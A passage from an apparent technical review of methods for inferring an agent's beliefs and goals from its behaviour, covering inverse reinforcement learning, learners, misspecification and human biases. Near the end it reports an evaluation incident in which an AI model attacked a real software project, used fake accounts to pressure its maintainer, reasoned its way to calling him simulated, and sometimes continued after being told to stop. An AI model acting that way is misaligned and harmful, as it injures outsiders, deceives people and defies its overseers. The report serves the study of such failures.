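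The robot can avoid this by occasionally pulling each arm regardless of what the person asks for. It does this less and less often but never stops, and the rest of the time it pulls the arm requested most often. Chan and colleagues prove that the average loss per round then shrinks to zero, provided the person asks most often for the arm with the best average so far.

People who learn badly can still be easy to help. Someone who follows the rule "win-stay, lose-shift" asks for the same arm again after a reward and switches after a failure. On their own, they never settle on the best arm. But the robot can infer from each request whether the last pull was rewarded, so it can do as well as if it saw the rewards itself. In simulations with four arms and 50 rounds, such a person with a trained robot earned an average of 3.5 fewer rewards than they would have by always pulling the best arm, compared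 with 3.2 fewer for the best unassisted strategy.

Chan and colleagues also tried to infer the arms' payoffs from a simulated person's first five requests. For three of the five learning strategies, assuming that the person already knew the best arm gave a worse estimate than ignoring the requests. Using the correct learning strategy gave a better estimate for all five. But assuming the wrong learning strategy can also do harm. A robot trained to help people who follow win-stay, lose-shift slightly reduced the payoffs of people who mostly asked for the arm with the best average. These people were all simulated, so we don't know which robot would be best for real ones.

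### Inferring goals from improvement

A learner's mistakes can reveal things that an expert's behaviour doesn't. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) gives the example of a driver practising on a new circuit. The driver gets into dangerous situations that an expert would never enter, and an observer can see which ones the driver learns to avoid.

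Alexis Jacq and colleagues introduced this problem in 2019 under the name "learning from a learner". They assume that the learner works out the value of each action under its current policy π₁, then uses the softmax rule on those values to get an improved policy π₂. With the noise scale set to 1, the rewards that explain this improvement are:

r(s, a) = log π₂(a | s) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) D(s′) + v(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

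Here D(s′) = Σₐ′ π₁(a′ | s′) log(π₁(a′ | s′)/π₂(a′ | s′)) measures how much the policy changed in state s′. As before, v can be any set of numbers. Once the learner stops improving, D is zero and the equation becomes Cao and colleagues' formula for an agent with a settled policy. Watching the learner improve lets the observer infer rewards before the learner becomes an expert, but it doesn't reduce the number of reward functions that fit. Shaping rewards change the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the learner would go through the same series of policies with or without them.

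In this method, P is the dynamics the learner uses to value its actions, so an observer who uses the true dynamics has to assume that the learner knows them. In tests on grids and simulated robots, Jacq and colleagues showed that a new agent trained on the inferred rewards could outperform the observed learner.

Ramponi and colleagues drop the assumption that the policy improves at every step, since people often get worse before they get better. They assume instead that the learner adjusts its policy in whichever direction would most quickly increase its expected reward. Suppose a learner chooses left with probability p, and left is worth w more than right. If the learner adjusts the log-odds of choosing left, each update changes them by:

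α p(1 − p) w

The learning rate α sets the size of the steps. If p is 0.5 and the log-odds rise from 0 to 0.5, then αw = 2, but the observer can't tell whether the learner cares a little and learns fast (w = 2, α = 1) or cares a lot and learns slowly (w = 20, α = 0.1). When there are several kinds of reward, the observer can still work out their relative sizes from which parts of the policy change most.

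A learner of this kind responds to actual outcomes, so the direction of each update depends on the true dynamics. The observer doesn't need to know what the learner predicts, or whether it predicts at all.

Ramponi and colleagues tested their method on a grid with five regions that had different rewards. The observer could recover the rewards from a single update if it had enough recordings to estimate the direction of improvement accurately. The method also worked for three learners that didn't follow its assumed rule, including one that used Q-learning. Jacq and colleagues' earlier method needed more updates for two of the four learners and failed for the one that followed the gradient. Ramponi and colleagues' method also found useful rewards for two simulated robots, while the earlier method failed on one of them. The robot comparison is hard to interpret because the newer method received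 a short list of suitable reward features, while the earlier one had to learn its reward function with a neural network.

The observer usually has to estimate the learner's policy from recordings made while that policy was changing. Combining many recordings reduces random error but mixes different policies. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) estimates the policy from small groups of recordings. It assumes that the observer knows the learning rate and that the rate is small enough for the policy to change little within a group.

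### With fewer assumptions about learning

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer without knowing the learning rule. Suppose the observer knows only that the agent's average loss per step, compared with the best possible choices, shrinks towards zero. An agent that always takes the same action could meet this condition because that action is the best, or because all actions are equally good. No method can tell these cases apart, so the observer can't recover the rewards in general.

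The observer can still learn which action is best by assuming that it is the agent's most recent one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, an observer who follows this guess has a total loss at most 1 greater than the agent's. This guess could be enough for a program that recommends films, but not for one that must choose a substitute when the favourite isn't available.

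Observers can learn more about an agent that follows the softmax rule and whose reward estimates approach the true rewards. They can combine all of the agent's choices, because early mistakes make up a shrinking share of the record. If the errors in the agent's estimates add up to at most √t after t steps, their average is at most 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.01 after 10,000. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that once the agent has tried every action, the observer's average error shrinks at nearly the same rate, though their bound on this error is loose for rarely chosen actions. The observer must know the noise scale and can infer the rewards only up to an added constant.

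Sometimes an observer cares more about how an agent's beliefs changed than about its final beliefs. Alihan Hüyük, Daniel Jarrett and Mihaela van der Schaar developed inverse contextual bandits for this purpose in 2022. In a contextual bandit, the decision-maker sees information about a new case, such as a patient and an available organ, before each decision, and the decision doesn't affect which case comes next. Hüyük and his colleagues assume that the decision-maker acts on a current belief about how much each feature of a case contributes to the benefit, and revises this belief over time. Only one of their two algorithms assumes a particular way of learning.

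They tested the algorithms on simulated and real liver transplant data, and estimated how the weight doctors gave each feature changed over time. The inferred beliefs could be checked only in the simulations, where the true beliefs were known. If doctors start giving more livers to the sickest patients, they may have learned that these patients benefit more than expected, or come to think that urgency matters more. As with the diner, we would need other evidence to tell which.

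### Agents that store values without predicting outcomes

Q-learning is a model-free method, meaning that it stores action values but no transition probabilities. After each step, it makes this adjustment:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The term in brackets is the difference between what the action turned out to be worth and what the learner expected. Rawat and Rust explain that these values converge to the correct ones if the learner tries every action in every state often enough and gradually reduces α. A model-based learner instead estimates the transition probabilities and calculates the values from them. With enough experience, both kinds of learner reach the same values and behave identically.

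Model-based and model-free agents can behave differently when something changes. Suppose an observer announces a bonus of 1 for crossing the river. A model-based agent immediately raises its log-odds of an attempt by p, its believed chance of success. A model-free agent doesn't change its behaviour until it has received the bonus. An observer who applied the bonus method to the model-free agent's first few attempts would conclude that the agent was certain it would fail.

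Psychologists use the same idea in a test called outcome devaluation. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. They then gave the rats a drug that made them ill after eating one of the foods. The rats later pressed the lever less if its food was the one that had made them ill. The lever delivered no food during this test, so the rats couldn't have learned from the results of pressing it and must have remembered which food it produced. In a later experiment, Adams found that rats with much more training kept pressing anyway, as one would expect if pressing had become a habit.

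The two-step task, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011, gives hundreds of useful tests per person, whereas devaluation usually gives only one per animal. In a simplified version, option A leads to room X 70% of the time and room Y 30% of the time, while option B does the reverse. Each room sometimes gives a reward, and the chance of reward in each room changes slowly, so people have to keep learning.

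Suppose all the values start at 0.5. Someone chooses A, unusually ends up in room Y, and wins a reward. A simple model-free learner raises the value of A to 0.6 and becomes more likely to choose it again. A model-based learner instead raises the value of Y to 0.6. A is then worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53 and B is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57, so the learner becomes more likely to switch to B. Daw and colleagues found that people showed a mixture of both patterns.

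This evidence is weaker than it first appears. Thomas Akam and colleagues showed in 2015 that a model-free learner can imitate planning if it remembers where it last won. It can learn the habit "after a win in Y, choose B" without ever calculating where B leads. Conversely, Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare found in 2020 that people who plan with a false model of the task's dynamics can seem partly model-free. When Feher da Silva and Hare explained the task in more detail, people's choices became almost entirely model-based. Many people in earlier studies may therefore have been planning but misunderstood how the task worked.

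### Inferring how animals learn

Researchers can also try to infer an animal's learning rule from its choices. In 2020, Zoe Ashwood and colleagues developed a method that estimates how an animal's policy changes from one trial to the next and splits each change into learning and random drift. They applied it to rats and to mice learning to report where a pattern appeared on a screen. For the mice, a standard gradient rule called REINFORCE, much like the one Ramponi and colleagues assume, explained only 30% of the changes on average. Adding baselines, the levels a reward must exceed to count as good, raised this to 92%. The baselines gave the model more freedom to fit the data, but such a large difference suggests an observer who assumed the standard rule would be badly wrong about these mice.

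A newer approach uses a neural network to find the rule. In 2025, Li Ji-An, Marcus Benna and Marcelo Mattar trained networks with only one to four units to predict the choices of individual people and animals in six reward-learning tasks. The networks often predicted better than standard models of learning, and they were small enough to show how each reward changed the next choice. An observer could train such a network on the diner's evenings at the dumpling stall. Even if it predicted every visit as well as possible, a number inside it that rose with each plate could represent either the diner's belief about the supply of dumplings or the diner's taste for them.

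## Telling a false model from poor planning, noise and different goals

With four years left until retirement, the taxi driver in the earlier example serviced a sound car 55.6% of the time. Suppose another driver in the same position does so only 27% of the time. This driver may wrongly believe that servicing does nothing. But a driver who knows exactly what a service does, and thinks only about this year's earnings, would also service the car 27% of the time, because a service costs 1 now and pays off later. So would a driver who plans years ahead but doesn't care about the extra money a sound car earns. (Extra noise can't be the whole explanation, since it would only bring the rate closer to 50%.)

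These three drivers would respond differently to some changes. In the table, a service actually raises a sound car's chance of staying sound from 50% to 90%.

| Driver | Usual service rate | If paid 2 should the car be sound at the end of this year | After learning what a service really does | Chance of picking a sound car over a worn one, if both are free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks servicing is useless | 27% | 27% | 56% | 98% |
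| Thinks only about this year | 27% | 45% | 27% | 88% |
| Doesn't care about the extra earnings | 27% | 45% | 27% | 50% |

An observer who has only the usual service rates must assume how the driver plans and what the driver wants. If either assumption is wrong, the observer will attribute to the driver's beliefs behaviour that comes from the driver's planning or goals.

### How wrong assumptions distort inferred rewards

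Most of the theory concerns the opposite mistake, inferring the wrong rewards because of false assumptions about an agent's beliefs or planning. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines how far an agent can differ from the observer's assumptions before the inferred reward function favours the wrong behaviour.

Mistakes about the choice rule can be fairly harmless. Suppose the observer assumes an action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its value, calculated as if the agent will act optimally afterwards. The inferred reward function then has the same best policies as the true one, provided the agent takes the best action in each state more often than any other. The driver who thinks only about this year doesn't meet this condition, because they usually skip servicing, which is the better choice.

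Mistakes about the discount factor are more serious. Let f_γ(R) be the policy that a choice rule predicts for an agent with reward function R and discount factor γ. Skalse and Abate's theorem makes three assumptions:

- Adding shaping rewards with the same discount factor never changes the rule's prediction, as is true of the softmax rule.
- The observer assumes a discount factor γ₁ that differs from the agent's own, γ₂.
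- In at least one state, the agent's action affects what happens next.

Under these assumptions, the observer may infer a reward function R̂ that fits the behaviour perfectly, so that f_γ₁(R̂) = f_γ₂(R), but has different optimal policies from the true reward function R.

For example, suppose a contractor chooses between a job worth 1 today and a job worth 2 next month. With γ = 0.9, the later job is worth 1.8, and the contractor picks it 69% of the time. An observer who assumes γ = 0.95 can explain the same behaviour in many ways, provided each explanation makes the later job worth 1.8 at that discount factor.

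| What the observer thinks the later job brings | Value at γ = 0.95 | Value at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 next month | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| A cost of 93.2 today and 100 next month | 1.8 | −3.2 |
| 96.8 today and a cost of 100 next month | 1.8 | 6.8 |

All three explanations fit the contractor's choices equally well. But if the observer accepted the second and used it to advise the contractor, whose discount factor is 0.9, the observer would recommend taking the job worth 1 today.

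*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that even small errors in the discount factor or the dynamics can do a lot of damage. Skalse and Abate had written in 2022 that such errors would "presumably" do little. In the example, if the observer's discount factor were only half as wrong, sums twice as large would cause the same disagreement, so no error is small enough to be safe.

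The 2024 paper measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, if they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, if they rank them in opposite orders. If the observer has the discount factor even slightly wrong, they can't be sure of getting within any distance smaller than 0.5 of the true reward function. The explanations that fit include a huge investment and a huge loan, which rank policies in nearly opposite orders, so the true reward function can't be close to both.

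The same holds for errors in the assumed dynamics, if rewards can depend on where the agent ends up. For the earlier agent, whose reward is 102 for crossing the river and −100 for failing, raising the chance of success from 50% to 51% roughly triples the expected value of an attempt.

These worst cases depend on rewards that few observers would take seriously. If the observer knows that no single payment or cost in the contractor's work exceeds 10, the most misleading investment costs 7.7 today and returns 10 next month. It is worth 1.3 to the contractor, so the advice would still be to take the later job. Limits on the size or form of rewards therefore do much to prevent small errors from having large effects, and an observer should be able to justify those limits.

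### Tolerating a mismatch

An observer who only wants to train a machine may not need the right reward function. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano et al., 2020) considers a learner whose environment differs from the expert's, such as a robot that trains in a simulator. It proves a limit on how much this difference can reduce the performance of a learner that tries to match how often the expert visits each state. The limit is proportional to the largest difference between the two sets of transition probabilities and to γ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. The latter is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99, so the limit is too loose to tell us much about a learner that must plan far ahead.

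They also show that inferring a reward function in the expert's environment and then optimising it in the learner's can go wrong. Their method adds an imaginary opponent that replaces some of the learner's actions during training with the most damaging ones, so the learner has to find behaviour that works even when its actions don't have the expected effect. The user must choose in advance how often the opponent acts. The method can produce a robust imitator, but it isn't designed to infer what the expert believed.

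### Learning how someone plans

Another option is to learn the planning process from data. Shah and colleagues tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), using simulated agents in grid worlds. Some of the agents were short-sighted, and others were overconfident or underconfident that their moves would work. The researchers trained a neural network to predict an agent's policy from a map and a reward function.

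Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't separate an agent's planning from its goals, so Shah and colleagues tried two ways of adding information. In the first, they knew the agent's rewards in some tasks, used those tasks to train a neural network that modelled the agent's planning, and then inferred the rewards in other tasks. In the second, they knew none of the rewards, so they trained the network to plan almost optimally and then adjusted the network and the rewards together, which in effect assumes that the agent is roughly rational.

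Learning the planner could give better estimates of the rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less accurately than a standard exact algorithm, and this loss was much larger than the gain from learning the bias. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, researchers would need to combine data with what they already know about human biases. The loss came from the networks of the time and is not inherent in the method, so with better networks the gain might outweigh it. The 2025 proposal for supervised reward inference keeps the tasks with known rewards but drops the separate planner, so it avoids this loss.

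### When irrational behaviour reveals more

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, instead studied what an observer gains by knowing the bias. They created biased agents by altering the Bellman equation. A short-sighted agent, for instance, gives too little weight to later rewards, and an optimistic one gives too much probability to good outcomes. (In this report's terms, the optimist has a false internal dynamics model.)

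Treating biased agents as merely noisy often produced poor estimates of their rewards, which could be worse than the observer's initial guess. But in all three environments tested, some kinds and amounts of irrationality revealed more about the rewards than perfectly rational behaviour did, provided the observer used the correct model of the bias.

In one of their illustrations, a rational agent avoids a hole whatever the rewards are. In a version with invented numbers, two prizes lie on thin ice, one worth 4 and the other worth 1, and the observer doesn't know which is which. Falling through is worth −10, and the true chance of falling is 50% on either route. An agent who knows this stays on the bank 94% of the time, so the observer usually learns nothing about the prizes. An optimist who puts the chance at 10% goes for the larger prize 88% of the time and the smaller one 6% of the time.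 After seeing the optimist head for a prize once, an observer who knows about the optimism can be 94% sure that it is the larger one.

An observer who assumes that the optimist knows the true risk can still tell which prize is larger, but gets the values badly wrong, inferring 15.2 and 9.8 to explain the optimist's choices.

Chan, Critch and Dragan explain the advantage through mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another:

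I(rewards; behaviour) = H(behaviour) − H(behaviour | rewards)

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. Behaviour is informative if it varies a lot with the rewards but is predictable once the rewards are known. Irrationality can also reduce this information. For example, the taxi driver who thinks only about this year services the car 27% of the time, no matter how valuable a sound car will be next year.

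Getting the correct model of an agent's bias is hard in practice for an observer who wants to infer the agent's beliefs. Chan, Critch and Dragan wrote the equations that their agents followed, but nobody has such equations for a real person.

### Did an AI model think its target was unreal?

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, was measuring the hacking skills of several models. It had given them internet access and switched off their cyber safeguards. One of them, Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

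The model had described the people it targeted as "personas", which suggested that it falsely believed they were characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the episode. On long tasks, a model continues from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers took such a summary from just before a key step in the attack and replaced misleading words such as "personas". They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was outside the scope of the exercise and that the model was using the real internet. A simulator with no internet connection supplied the results of the model's subsequent actions.

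They ran the replay 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, and counted preparing for a further attack as continuing the attack. They also gave the model the same summaries and asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When they added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

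If a false belief about the maintainer had been the only cause, correcting it should have reduced the attacks. But the researchers could only change what the model was told, not necessarily what it believed. In the runs with all 16 clarifications, they asked the model about the maintainer again after every turn, and as the attack went on, it increasingly said that the maintainer was simulated. Nothing it had seen seemed to justify this. Another AI model reviewed the results of its actions and judged that they were evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the 25 runs, and evidence for a link in only one run.

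Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion made its current approach acceptable. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave when asked if the maintainer was real. For instance, Mythos 5 often inferred from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers use such assistants. All 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This suggests motivated reasoning, but the maintainer was in fact real, and bad arguments for a true conclusion are easier to overlook. A better test would include a case in which the model could finish its task only if the target was real, to see whether its errors then supported the conclusion that the target was real.

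If the explanation is right, it complicates inferring beliefs from behaviour. Nearly all the methods assume that an agent's beliefs and rewards are separate and that together they determine its actions. An agent whose beliefs change to suit its goals has no fixed internal dynamics model to recover.

The replay also fits an agent that has the right belief but doesn't use it when planning, like the driver who can recite the stopping distance on ice. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with attacks contained any explicit reasoning about harm. The edited summary still listed the attack among the next steps, so Mythos 5 may partly have been following an existing plan.

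Alternatively, the model may have cared too little about harm. Anthropic's explanation includes both beliefs and goals. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which also covers three earlier incidents, attributes the behaviour to weak operational security, motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of AISI's 43 runs, and calls the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

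Another limitation of the replay was that its maintainer really was simulated, so a model that suspected this would have been right. In only 9% of runs did Mythos 5 consider that its tools' results might be simulated, so this suspicion is unlikely to explain an attack rate of 100%. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the main comparison because it suspected a simulation too often.

Good behaviour raises a similar question. In another test with 100 invented scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, the later Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 in none. The later Anthropic models were much more likely to recognise that the test was about their conduct, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement comes from better training. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*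 (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about this.

Reading a model's reasoning may not show which explanation is right, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic looked for this inside Mythos 5.2 and found signs, in 43% of audit transcripts, that awareness of being tested had affected a choice. But cheema found little in Anthropic's published results about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much.

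### Checks an observer can make

The most useful check is to observe the agent in a new situation where the rival explanations predict different behaviour. An observer who has recorded the taxi driver's usual choices could offer the driver the payment for a car that is sound at the end of the year. If the driver thinks servicing is useless, the service rate should stay at 27%, but under either of the other explanations it should rise to 45%. About 40 decisions would typically be enough to favour the right prediction by 20 to 1. Reddy and colleagues made a related check by using beliefs recovered from some tasks to infer a simulated user's goal in another.

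The observer can also ask the agent what it believes, preferably in more than one way. In the AISI replay, six of the seven models compared often continued the attack even though they said it would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. It also helps to ask at several points during the task, since a single question at the start would have missed the change in Mythos 5's answers. If the taxi driver correctly describes what a service does but still skips it, short-sightedness or indifference becomes more likely, though the driver may be repeating a leaflet without believing it.

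Finally, the observer should fit several models to the same choices, including one with accurate beliefs and limited planning. A model with more adjustable parameters will nearly always fit better, so the observer should compare the models on choices not used for fitting. It also helps to simulate short-sighted drivers with accurate beliefs and run the whole analysis on them. If it classifies many of these drivers as holding false beliefs, the same result for a real driver can't be trusted.

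Sometimes several explanations still fit the behaviour after all of this, and the observer has to act anyway. A garage that wants the taxi driver to come in more often could send a leaflet about the benefits of servicing, but this would work only if the driver had underestimated them. Making the service free would raise the rate from 27% to 50% for all three drivers in the table.
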